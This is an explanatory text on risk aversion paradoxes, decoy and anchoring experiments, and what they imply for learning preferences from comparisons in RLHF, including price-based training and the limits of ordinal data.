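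Some recent theories are designed to prevent extrapolation from small bets to large ones. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the strength of loss aversion varies with the size of the gamble, so a person can refuse all sufficiently small bets of a given kind and still accept a large one if the possible gain is big enough.

### Do people show the assumed pattern?

In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) tested the premise by varying the sums offered to the same person. They gave 590 students at Georgia State University 28 choices each between a certain amount and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. One choice was between $15 for certain and an even chance of $7 or $25, and another was between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145. In both, the gamble could leave the student $8 worse off or $10 better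 off than the certain amount.

The estimated probability of choosing the safe option fell from 68% when the certain amount was $15 to 33% when it was $135, crossing 50% at around $60. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the premise of the paradox is false for these students. This is strong evidence against assuming that a person who refuses a small bet once will always refuse it.

But it is also awkward for the traditional theory. The test assumes that students add the experiment's money to everything else they own. If so, another $120 should hardly affect how a student with a few thousand dollars feels about losing $8. A simpler explanation is that $8 looks large next to $15 and small next to $135, which would mean that the students were not thinking about their total wealth.

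Cox and Sadiraj had left open whether people show their second pattern, which involves only gains. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, found evidence that they do. Most of their 41 German students preferred certain amounts, ranging from €3,000 to €110,000, over an even chance of getting €100 less or €110 more. Majorities of Indian students made similar choices with amounts in rupees. To afford such sums, the experimenters in Germany made payment depend on an unlikely win at a casino. Harrison and colleagues object that the students may have regarded the money as hypothetical, so it remains uncertain how people would choose if they really had €110,000.

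An experiment at Erasmus University Rotterdam tested Rabin's diagnosis. Of 77 students, 88% refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. The experimenters then described one gamble in two ways, with the same final payoffs. They adjusted the odds for each student but kept them near even. When the gamble was described as a possible loss from a payment the students had just received, 78% refused it, compared with 62% when it was described as a choice between €10 for certain and a chance of €21 or nothing.

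Theories based on final wealth can't explain that difference, because final wealth is the same under both descriptions. The result supports reference dependence, but most students were cautious even when they saw no loss, and a gap of 16 points among 77 people is a rough measure of how much loss aversion contributes.

### Fitting a function to refusals

A refusal may also reflect doubts about the odds. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) repeats Rabin's exercise for people who hold their own beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and finds that the extreme implications disappear. If George thinks he has only a 47% chance of winning, he refuses to risk $10 for $11 even if every dollar is worth the same to him. He would still risk $100 for $120. This doesn't explain why he would refuse a bet on a coin he trusts, but people seldom know the exact odds outside a laboratory.

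Real choices are also inconsistent, so economists fit models in which people pick the better gamble more than half the time but not always. One of the most common is logit, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities as the scores. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that such models have their own problem at larger stakes. In its example, Anne's utility for x dollars is proportional to x^0.2 and Bob's to x^0.7. Anne is more averse to risk than Bob, and her choices are less noisy.

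Anne and Bob choose between $14 for certain and an even chance of $6 or $22. Anne takes the safe option 64% of the time and Bob 63%. When all the amounts are three times as large, the model predicts 68% for Anne and 77% for Bob, so Anne, who was slightly more cautious at the lower stakes, is now more likely than Bob to gamble. Tripling the stakes multiplies the difference in utility between the options by 1.25 for Anne and by 2.16 for Bob, so noise affects his choices much less than before and hers only slightly less.

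Sung and Wincelberg prove that the two most widely used families of utility functions produce such reversals under a very broad range of assumptions about noise. The reversals remain even if the noise differs between people or between pairs of gambles. Other families avoid them, including mixtures of two functions of the usual kind. An economist who saw only small bets could therefore fit them well with a standard utility function and still get the comparison between Anne and Bob backwards at larger stakes.

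Suppose an adviser manages George's savings and knows only that he would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If the adviser fits a concave utility of wealth to these refusals, they will turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $1 million. If they use Cox and Sadiraj's utility of income, they will accept an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412. George's refusals may be sincere, but both functions reproduce them, so the adviser has to ask him about a larger bet to find out which function is wrong about his savings.

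## Decoys and anchors in consumer experiments

An adviser who asks George about a larger bet assumes that he already has a preference about it and that the question won't change it. Experiments with shoppers cast doubt on this. Their choices depended on which other products they saw, or on an arbitrary number they had just considered, so no single utility function fits them all.

### A beer that almost nobody chooses

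In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Two numbers described each product. For beer, these were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating from 0 to 100, based on a blind taste test. One beer cost $1.80 and was rated 50, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70.

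Some students also saw a third beer, such as one that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The $1.80 beer with a rating of 50 dominates it, because it has a higher rating at the same price. The $2.60 beer doesn't, because it costs more. Huber and colleagues call such a third option asymmetrically dominated, or a decoy. The option that dominates it is the target, and the other is the competitor.

Nobody has a good reason to buy a decoy, and the students picked one in only about 2% of cases, but its presence changed their other choices. In a choice between two beers, 43% of students chose a particular one when there was no decoy. Its share rose to 63% when they added a decoy that it dominated, but fell to 35% with a decoy in a different position. One restaurant's share rose from 70% to 91% with a decoy. The option that dominated the decoy gained share in 18 of the 24 combinations tested, and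 the average change across all 24 was a gain of 9 percentage points. At most 40 students saw any one combination, so the individual figures are rough, but the average is better supported.

The decoy's effect depended on its position. The table lists possible decoys for the cheaper beer and the target's average gain across all six kinds of product.

| Decoy | Price | Quality | Gain for the target |
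|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Much worse | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| More expensive | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Worse and more expensive | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Two weeks later, 93 of the students faced the same choices without decoys. They picked the targets 53% of the time, compared with 56% with decoys. Huber and colleagues attribute this smaller difference to students repeating their earlier choices.

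### Independence and regularity

The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of a theory by the psychologist Duncan Luce, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same whatever else is available. Suppose 43% of people choose the target and 57% choose the competitor, and then a decoy is added that attracts 2%. The target and competitor must keep their ratio of 43 to 57, so their shares fall to about 42% and 56%. A rise in the target's share to 63% would violate IIA.

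Choices among ordinary products violate IIA too. A new cheap lager will probably take more customers from an existing cheap lager than from an expensive ale. This pattern still satisfies regularity, a weaker condition under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one of the original options. In 1977 Luce called regularity the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted, but Huber and colleagues found that adding decoys produced choices that violated it.

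A violation of regularity is harder to explain than a violation of IIA. Suppose every student had a fixed ranking of the beers, however much the rankings differed. When a decoy appeared, each student would either keep their original choice or switch to the decoy, so nobody would switch from the competitor to the target. Different but consistent tastes can therefore explain cycles in majority votes, but not a rise in the target's share when the decoy is added.

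Decoys can also produce choices that a Bradley–Terry model cannot fit, even when people see only two options at a time. Suppose drinkers split evenly between the target and the competitor, and 99% choose the target over the decoy. Under Bradley–Terry, the target and the competitor then have equal scores, so 99% should also choose the competitor over the decoy. But the competitor costs 80 cents more than the decoy, and if even 10% of drinkers prefer to save the money, no set of scores fits all three frequencies. Huber and colleagues point out that this problem affects any model that assigns each option a single utility and derives choices from the differences.

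### Relative thinking

Huber and colleagues suggested several explanations for the effect. One is that people compare the options two at a time and count wins, which favours the target because it always beats the decoy. Another is that a wider range makes a given difference look smaller. A decoy with a rating of 40 stretches the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so the competitor's lead of 20 points may seem smaller.

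The economists Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein later built a general model on this second idea, which they call relative thinking. For each attribute, such as price or quality, the range is the difference in value between the best and worst options on display. The wider the range, the less weight a person gives to each unit of value on that attribute. The weight falls more slowly than the range grows, so when only two options are on display, a larger difference between them still counts for more in total.

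Suppose George divides each difference by the square root of the range, and a point of quality is worth 5 cents to him. With only the two original beers on display, the better one leads by 20 points, or 100 cents, which counts as 100/√100 = 10. The cheaper one saves him 80 cents, which counts as 80/√80 = 8.9. He buys the better beer.

Now the shop adds the decoy with a rating of 40. The quality range grows to 30 points, or 150 cents, so the better beer's lead counts as only 100/√150 = 8.2. The price range is still 80 cents, so the saving still counts as 8.9, and George switches to the cheaper beer.

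The same mechanism distorts what an assistant can learn from George's purchases. Suppose he usually shops at a small store where prices run from $1.80 to $2.05 and quality from 50 to 70. The ranges are 25 cents for price and 100 cents for quality, so he divides price differences by 5 and quality differences by 10. Each cent of price therefore counts twice as much as a cent's worth of quality, and he will pay at most 2.5 cents for an extra point of quality. An assistant that watches him choose there will conclude that a point is worth 2.5 cents to him.

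The assistant then shops for George at a large store, where prices run from $1.80 to $5.80 and quality again runs from 50 to 70. It can buy a beer rated 50 for $1.80 or one rated 70 for $2.60. The assistant values quality at 2.5 cents a point, so it buys the cheaper beer rather than pay 80 cents for extra quality it values at 50. George would choose the better beer, because he now divides price differences by √400 = 20, so the saving counts as 4 and the extra quality as 10. The better beer is also the right choice if we ignore the weights, because the extra quality is worth a dollar to him and costs 80 cents.

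An assistant that had learned from George's choices at the large store would make the opposite mistake. It would conclude that a point is worth 10 cents and pay up to $2 for 20 points that are worth only $1 to him. More observations from either store would make its estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Showing George only two beers at a time solves the problem if they differ only in price and quality. The range of each attribute is then the difference between the two beers, so George chooses the beer with the larger advantage, as he should. This no longer works when there are more attributes. Suppose one beer is a dollar cheaper, while the other has three small advantages, each worth 25 cents to George. The dollar counts as √100 = 10 and each small advantage as √25 = 5, so the three together count as 15. He chooses the second beer, although the first is worth 25 cents more to him.

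Huber and colleagues' results only partly support the range explanation. Decoys that widened the range on the target's weaker attribute worked best, and those that didn't widen it had no significant effect. Under the range explanation, the "much worse" decoy should also have had a larger effect than the "worse" one, but both added 13 points. Huber and colleagues conclude that the range alone is not enough to explain the effect.

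Researchers disagree even on whether a wider range of values raises or lowers an attribute's weight. Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl proposed a model in which people pay more attention to an attribute when the options differ more on it, so a wider range increases its weight. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, attribute decoy effects to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs. In their model, this difficulty makes choices between two options noisy but unbiased, and choices from larger sets biased.

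### Decoys outside the questionnaire

For three decades, most marketing researchers regarded the decoy effect as large and reliable. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noticed that nearly all the evidence came from products described entirely by numbers. In a shop, people can see the picture on a television or taste a drink. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies to test whether decoys work under such conditions.

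In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. When people saw the probabilities as numbers, the decoy doubled the share who chose the riskier gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they saw the chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

Televisions gave similar results. A decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a rating described the picture quality, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when people saw a sample image instead. A repeat with about 4,000 people online again found an effect with ratings, but found none with images.

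Frederick and colleagues found a significant effect in four of five cases in which people saw only numbers. When a picture or a verbal description accompanied the numbers, they found it in two of five. They found none in 27 studies in which people could see, touch or taste at least one attribute, or read about it in words alone. In one of these, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%, perhaps because people associated the normal version with the bad one.

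Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate some well-known results. In an earlier experiment, 59 MBA students chose between magazine subscriptions. Without a decoy, 43% chose a combined print and web subscription, and 72% did when the list included a print-only subscription at the same price. When Frederick and colleagues repeated this with 256 people at a public picnic, the shares were 26% and 23%.

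These studies are strong evidence against treating the decoy effect as a general law of shopping, but they don't show that IIA holds. The meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that added options robustly shift the relative shares of the existing ones. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Evidence from actual purchases is still limited. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) notes that relatively little research has looked for decoy effects outside the laboratory.

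Decoys are likely to matter most when people compare rows of numbers. In other settings, a new option may help a similar option, hurt it or do neither, and a model estimated without the new option can't predict which.

### Prices and social security numbers

A decoy affects choices while people are looking at it, but an anchor, a number people consider before they state a value, can keep influencing them after it is gone. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, so someone whose number ended in 34 considered a price of $34. The students then stated the most they would pay.

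The students had good reason to answer honestly, because a random device determined whether one of their answers would lead to a real sale. Even so, students with above-median numbers stated values 57% to 107% higher than the other students did. The table shows averages for the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
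| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Although the values differed so much between groups, their order was stable. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the other. Nearly all would therefore choose the keyboard over the trackball. But if the choice were between the keyboard and $30, these averages suggest that people with low numbers would tend to take the money and people with high numbers the keyboard.

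The social security numbers should have had no bearing on the stated values, but the correlations between the two ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52. The anchor therefore accounted for between 10% and 27% of the variation, and other influences accounted for the rest.

### The price of an unpleasant noise

Students may be unsure what a keyboard is worth to them because they haven't used it. Ariely and colleagues therefore used an experience that people could sample in full. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. They then asked one group whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents, asked a second group the same question with 50 cents, and did not ask a third group.

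Participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept for listening to the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The computer drew a random price. If that price was higher than the participant's, the participant heard the noise and received the computer's price. Otherwise, nothing happened. Participants therefore did best to state their true minimum, because asking for more could only lose them a deal worth taking.

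People who had considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those with no anchor. All groups asked for more when the noise was longer. The averages were 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds, and the ratios between these prices did not differ significantly between groups. After nine rounds, the groups' prices were no closer together than before.

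The effect persisted in another experiment with higher stakes, in which 90 students named the payment they wanted for listening to noises lasting up to ten minutes. They first considered an amount based on the first three digits of their social security number. Those with above-median numbers asked for $5.76 on average and the others for $3.55. The order of the questions also mattered. Students wanted $5.56 for a 300-second noise if they had first priced one of 100 seconds, but only $3.65 if they had first priced one of 600 seconds.

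Competition did not remove the effect of the anchor either. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise, with anchors of 10 cents or $1. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. Bids within each group converged over time, but on a level that reflected the group's anchor.

### Coherent arbitrariness

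Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People respond sensibly to differences in quality or quantity, but the level they start from is arbitrary. The researchers' explanation is that people begin with a wide range of acceptable prices. In their first decision, they settle on one price in that range, for whatever reason, and they keep later decisions consistent with it.

Suppose George would pay anything between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Someone asks if he would buy the ordinary bottle for $25, and he happens to agree. He now has to value the rare bottle at more than $25. If he had happened to refuse, he might have valued both bottles at less.

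To test this explanation, Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students three different noises and three anchors. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. For the last noise, the first group asked for an average of 45 cents and the other group for 63, even though the first group had just considered 90 cents and the other 10, so the first anchor still had more influence than the latest one.

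Consistency tests can't detect this arbitrariness. A person who remembers past choices and respects transitivity will never contradict those choices, even if the first was an accident. George's purchases could satisfy Afriat's conditions, and an economist could construct a utility function that fits them. But if George had seen a different first price, he might have made different purchases, which a different function would fit equally well.

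Ariely and colleagues also describe earlier evidence that people value things mainly in relation to other things they are considering. In one study, people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. This insensitivity to quantity is strongest when different people value the small and large amounts. In another study, the difference between what people would pay for small and large quantities of household goods was 2.5 times as large when the same person valued both. An analyst with data from one range of quantities may therefore find a sensible relationship between quantity and value that doesn't hold in another range.

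### How far anchors reach

Anchors had weaker effects in later experiments. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tested them on ordinary goods and lotteries, and found that they had little influence on what people would pay or accept. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much anchors usually matter. If the weaker estimates are closer to the truth, most people have a rough idea of what such things are worth to them, and averaging their answers across different ways of asking could recover it.

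Anchors also seem to affect some judgments more than others. After the experiment with longer noises, the students ranked the 300-second noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone bad. Their social security numbers had strongly affected the prices but had no detectable influence on these rankings. In the experiment with three noises, participants also chose between hearing a noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of the others. With only 44 participants, chance could easily have produced this difference or hidden a larger one.

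These results suggest that comparing two experiences may be more reliable than pricing each, but a further experiment by Ariely and colleagues limits this conclusion. At Berkeley, 59 people tasted a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and heard the noise. The experimenters asked half of them whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup or hear the noise for one minute, and asked the other half the same question with three minutes of noise. Everyone then made a series of choices between a drink and a noise of a given length.

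On average, the group that had considered one minute of noise preferred the noise to the drink for up to 82 seconds, and the group that had considered three minutes preferred it for up to 162 seconds. Many people's choices between the drink and two minutes of noise therefore depended on the earlier question. The participants were making pairwise comparisons between two things they had just experienced, with no money involved.

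Anchors create a different identification problem from missing coverage. If an experimenter doesn't know whether George would prefer 20 kilos of bread, they can offers them to him. But if they ask directly how much noise is as bad as a cup of vinegar and Gatorade, the answer can change depending on which question came first. Randomizing the first question and averaging the answers gives a stable number, but someone has to decide that the average is what George wants.

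### Choosing among four answers

IIA matters in RLHF when people choose from more than two answers. Developers then usually replace the Bradley–Terry formula with its extension to larger sets, in which

P(answer chosen) = exp(its score) / (sum of exp(score) over all answers in the set).

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that this can give higher scores to the answers people like less. This happens because many answers are nearly identical. Suppose a model guesses someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%. If "feline" is added, "dog" should still get 50%, with "cat" and "feline" sharing the rest. But if all three have the same score, the formula gives each a third.

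Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% another, and each set contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. People who prefer the popular kind split evenly between its two answers, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. To match these frequencies, the unpopular answer's score must be ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than the others' scores. If each set contains just one answer of each kind, the frequencies are 60% and 40%, and the popular answer correctly gets a score about 0.41 higher.

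Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 was also used as the judge, told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. In both set-ups below, the judge chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time.

When each of 800 training examples contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the resulting reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher and predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. When each example instead contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the GPT-3.5 answer received 30% of the choices, and the three GPT-4 answers split the other 70%, or about 23% each. The reward model trained on these examples tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

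A theorem in the same paper gives the condition for this failure when there are two kinds of answer and people don't care which example of their preferred kind they get. The fitted scores favour a kind of answer only if people choosing from sets that contain both kinds pick it more often than they would at random. In a pair with one answer of each kind, random picking gives each 50%, so the scores always favour the kind that most people prefer.

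With larger sets, the result depends on the model that writes the answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first kind, and the starting model writes that kind 80% of the time. Among sets of four that contain both kinds, about 66% of the answers are the first kind. People choose that kind only 60% of the time, so it gets the lower score. The reward model can therefore penalize the kind of answer most people prefer because the starting model writes it more often.

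Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may also have flaws. In the Oppenheimer example, the simplest way to do this would not help. Picking the GPT-3.5 answer would count as three wins over GPT-4, but picking a GPT-4 answer would count as only one win over GPT-3.5. In 100 choices, GPT-3.5 would get 90 wins and GPT-4 only 70. Asking judges to rank all four answers would solve the problem if they consistently put their preferred kind of answer first, because GPT-4 would then win 210 of 300 comparisons.

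Data with only two answers per question thus largely avoid the failure in the usual kind of RLHF, but not in inclusive learning, a method that trains a language model to give different answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of people prefer a kind of message that has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer a kind that has 100. Inclusive learning makes each wording of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second, so the model produces the first kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long message usually has many more possible wordings than a short one.

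AI models can also violate IIA when they make choices themselves. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found mixed decoy effects in the language models of the time. A decoy for the cheaper product made Flan-T5 20 points more likely to choose it, but a decoy for the expensive product made the model 18 points less likely to choose that one.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a newer model, Jev, which receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They took cases where Jev split most of its probability between the right answer and a wrong one, and added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the probability of the right answer should have fallen from 66% to about 49%, but it fell only to 64%. The violation was useful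 here, because a paraphrase of a wrong answer is no reason to doubt the right one.

Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The other options then had almost no influence on an option's score, but choosing the highest-scoring option was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the whole list. With 128 options, the separate questions gave 69% accuracy, compared with 85% when Jev chose from the list.

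## Comparing answers in order to choose between models

Judges compare answers one prompt at a time, but a developer has to choose a whole model, which will answer every prompt. Training that improves some answers can make others worse, so the developer needs to know whether the gains outweigh the losses. The judges' comparisons don't show this, however careful and consistent the judges are.

### A date and a toast

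Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a model that differ on only two prompts. One prompt asks when a bridge opened, and the other asks for a wedding toast. Version A gives the right date and a clumsy toast, while version B gives the wrong date and a graceful toast. Everyone prefers the right date to the wrong one and the graceful toast to the clumsy one.

The developer could be a publisher of history textbooks or a company that helps people write speeches. The table shows what each improvement might be worth to them.

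| | Right date | Graceful toast | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook publisher | 6 | 1 | A |
| Speechwriting company | 1 | 3 | B |

Both developers would answer every comparison the same way, so their datasets would be identical. Any algorithm that receives only this dataset must recommend the same version to both, and one of them will get the wrong version.

A third version that gave both the right date and the graceful toast would be best for both developers, and the comparisons would be enough to identify it. The problem arises only when no available model gives the best answer to every prompt.

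### The theorem

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this argument formally in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They show that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons between answers to the same prompt can find the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. Their proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two preferences that agree about every pair of answers but weigh the prompts differently. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because the two preferences agree on those too.

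The theorem assumes finite numbers of prompts and answers. It concerns a single developer's preferences, so the result does not depend on disagreement between people. These preferences rank whole models and satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. The available models are those that the neural network can represent and that stay close enough to the starting model.

Whitfill and Slocum show that under these axioms the developer values a model by averaging the scores of its answers to each prompt and adding up the averages. The developer can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the ranking of models. But if they multiply the scores for one prompt by 10, they must do the same for all the others to keep that ranking. Ordinal comparisons don't determine the scale of each prompt's scores, and the choice between versions A and B depends on those scales.

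To test whether training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started. Some of these increases may have been avoidable, so they don't prove that the model had to do worse on those examples to do better on the rest.

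The theorem doesn't specify how bad the chosen model can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) answer that question in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* for a simplified language model that has a fixed set of strategies and limited ability to tell which one suits a question. Suppose the model can't tell 60 easy problems from 40 hard ones. A direct strategy scores 1 on every easy problem and 0 on every hard one, while a careful strategy of repeatedly checking the work scores 0.9 on every problem. The direct strategy wins 60 of the 100 comparisons but scores 60 in total, compared with 90 for the careful one.

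Zhao and colleagues prove that for any such model and any training method, there is an objective for which the method does badly, even with unlimited error-free comparisons. If the model has m strategies, the best available version outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of m. This is a worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller.

They also found signs of the problem in practice. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, usually preferred the direct answer. That choice is sensible for each question, but a model trained on such choices would learn to stop checking its work.

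### Prices for better answers

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask judges how much money the better answer is worth to them over the worse one. They hired five judges, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had experience rating language models, and took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. For each pair, the judge ranked the answers and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. In some cases, instead of entering an amount, they stated how many times as valuable the improvement was as a reference improvement.

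The researchers collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Nobody paid for an answer, and judges received about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. The researchers reported that stating an amount made each judgment take 6–10% longer. On a small set of pairs that several people judged, the judges agreed about 67% of the time.

To put the judges on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each judge's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. One of the highest values, 6.34, was for a list of common data structures when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message. One of the lowest, 0.13, was for the better of two adequate explanations of "nuclear family".

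These values replace the Bradley–Terry likelihood in training. If a judge valued an improvement at w, training minimizes

(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer − w)².

Ordinary training only pushes the better answer's score above the other's, and it counts every pair as one win. The new method trains for a gap of a particular size between the two scores, so one improvement worth 5 counts as much as five improvements worth 1. Like DPO, it doesn't need a separate reward model.

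A second theorem shows that this method finds the most preferred available model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, judges state their true values, and a dollar is worth the same to each judge however much they have already spent.

In the most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that judges could compare the models as a whole. Training on prices favoured the model the judge preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO, which trains on ordinary comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, prices matched the judge 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Prices clearly helped, although ordinary comparisons also favoured the judge's choice in most cases.

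The researchers also trained a Mistral model with seven billion parameters on the judgments. The percentages in the first five rows of the table show how often the trained model ranked a pair of answers the same way the judge had.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
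| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices did better on important pairs and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both models were close to chance overall, and both lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten. The results also depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, the model trained on prices ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and the DPO model 50%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. On three benchmarks with objective answers, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

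Another experiment used a reward model in place of people, so the strength of every preference was known exactly. Training on these strengths raised the average true score 50% more than DPO did. This result is better evidence of what perfectly accurate prices could achieve than of how well the five people's estimates worked.

### When votes reveal how much better an answer is

If judges make errors as the Bradley–Terry model describes, choice frequencies show how much people value each improvement, and developers don't need prices. With the scores in the first table, the publisher's judges would choose the right date 99.8% of the time and the graceful toast 73% of the time. The speechwriting company's judges would choose them 73% and 95% of the time. The two datasets now differ, and the formula recovers the gaps of 6 and 1 from the first and 1 and 3 from the second, so each developer gets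 the right version.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves a much more general result in favour of this approach. If developers know the curve that converts differences in score into choice probabilities, and the curve is never flat, an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from comparisons with no more trials than it would need if it observed the scores directly. The algorithm asks people to compare various outcomes with one fixed outcome, which puts all the scores on the same scale.

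The number of questions can be very large, however, because the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat for large differences. A gap of 6 gives the higher-scoring answer 99.75% of the votes and a gap of 7 gives it 99.91%, so it takes thousands of votes to tell the two gaps apart. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one vote on each pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from votes on other pairs that it treats as similar.

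Developers also need to know which curve converts vote shares into differences in score. Suppose version A wins 95% of the votes on one prompt, and version B wins 80% on each of two others. Under Bradley–Terry, A leads by 2.94 on its prompt and B leads by 1.39 on each of the others, or 2.77 in total, so A is better overall. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model in which errors follow a normal distribution. Under that model, A leads by 1.64 and B by a total of 1.68, so B is better. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, even exact choice probabilities may not determine the best policy.

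Zhao and colleagues consider a curve under which the probability of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of both values. Answers worth 2 and 1 then split the votes 67 to 33, and so do answers worth 200 and 100. The votes show how many times better one answer is than the other, but not how much value depends on the choice for that prompt. Zhao and colleagues prove that a method trained on such votes can choose a model far worse than the best one available.

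### Easy choices and important choices

Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. If both votes are 99 to 1, Bradley–Terry gives both improvements the same value, about 4.6.

Shubatt and Yang, whose theory of difficult trade-offs also accounts for decoy effects, offer a model of why this happens. In their model, the probability of choosing the better option depends on the ratio

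difference in total value / dissimilarity.

To find the dissimilarity, we add up the differences in value on each attribute, regardless of which option they favour. If one option is at least as good on every attribute, the ratio reaches its maximum of 1 and the choice is as easy as possible. The more the advantages of one option offset those of the other, the lower the ratio.

Suppose two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, and avoiding it is worth 1. The ratio of the difference in value to the dissimilarity is 1/1 = 1. In another pair, one answer has an advantage in accuracy worth 6, and the other has an advantage in readability worth 4. The more accurate answer is better by 2, but the dissimilarity is 6 + 4 = 10, so the ratio is only 0.2. With the curve from Shubatt and Yang's simulations, and a 1% rate of slips on the easiest choices, 99% of people choose the answer without the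 spelling mistake and 55% choose the more accurate answer. Bradley–Terry converts these votes to gaps of 4.6 and 0.2. The gap for the spelling correction is therefore about 22 times the other gap, although the correction is worth half as much.

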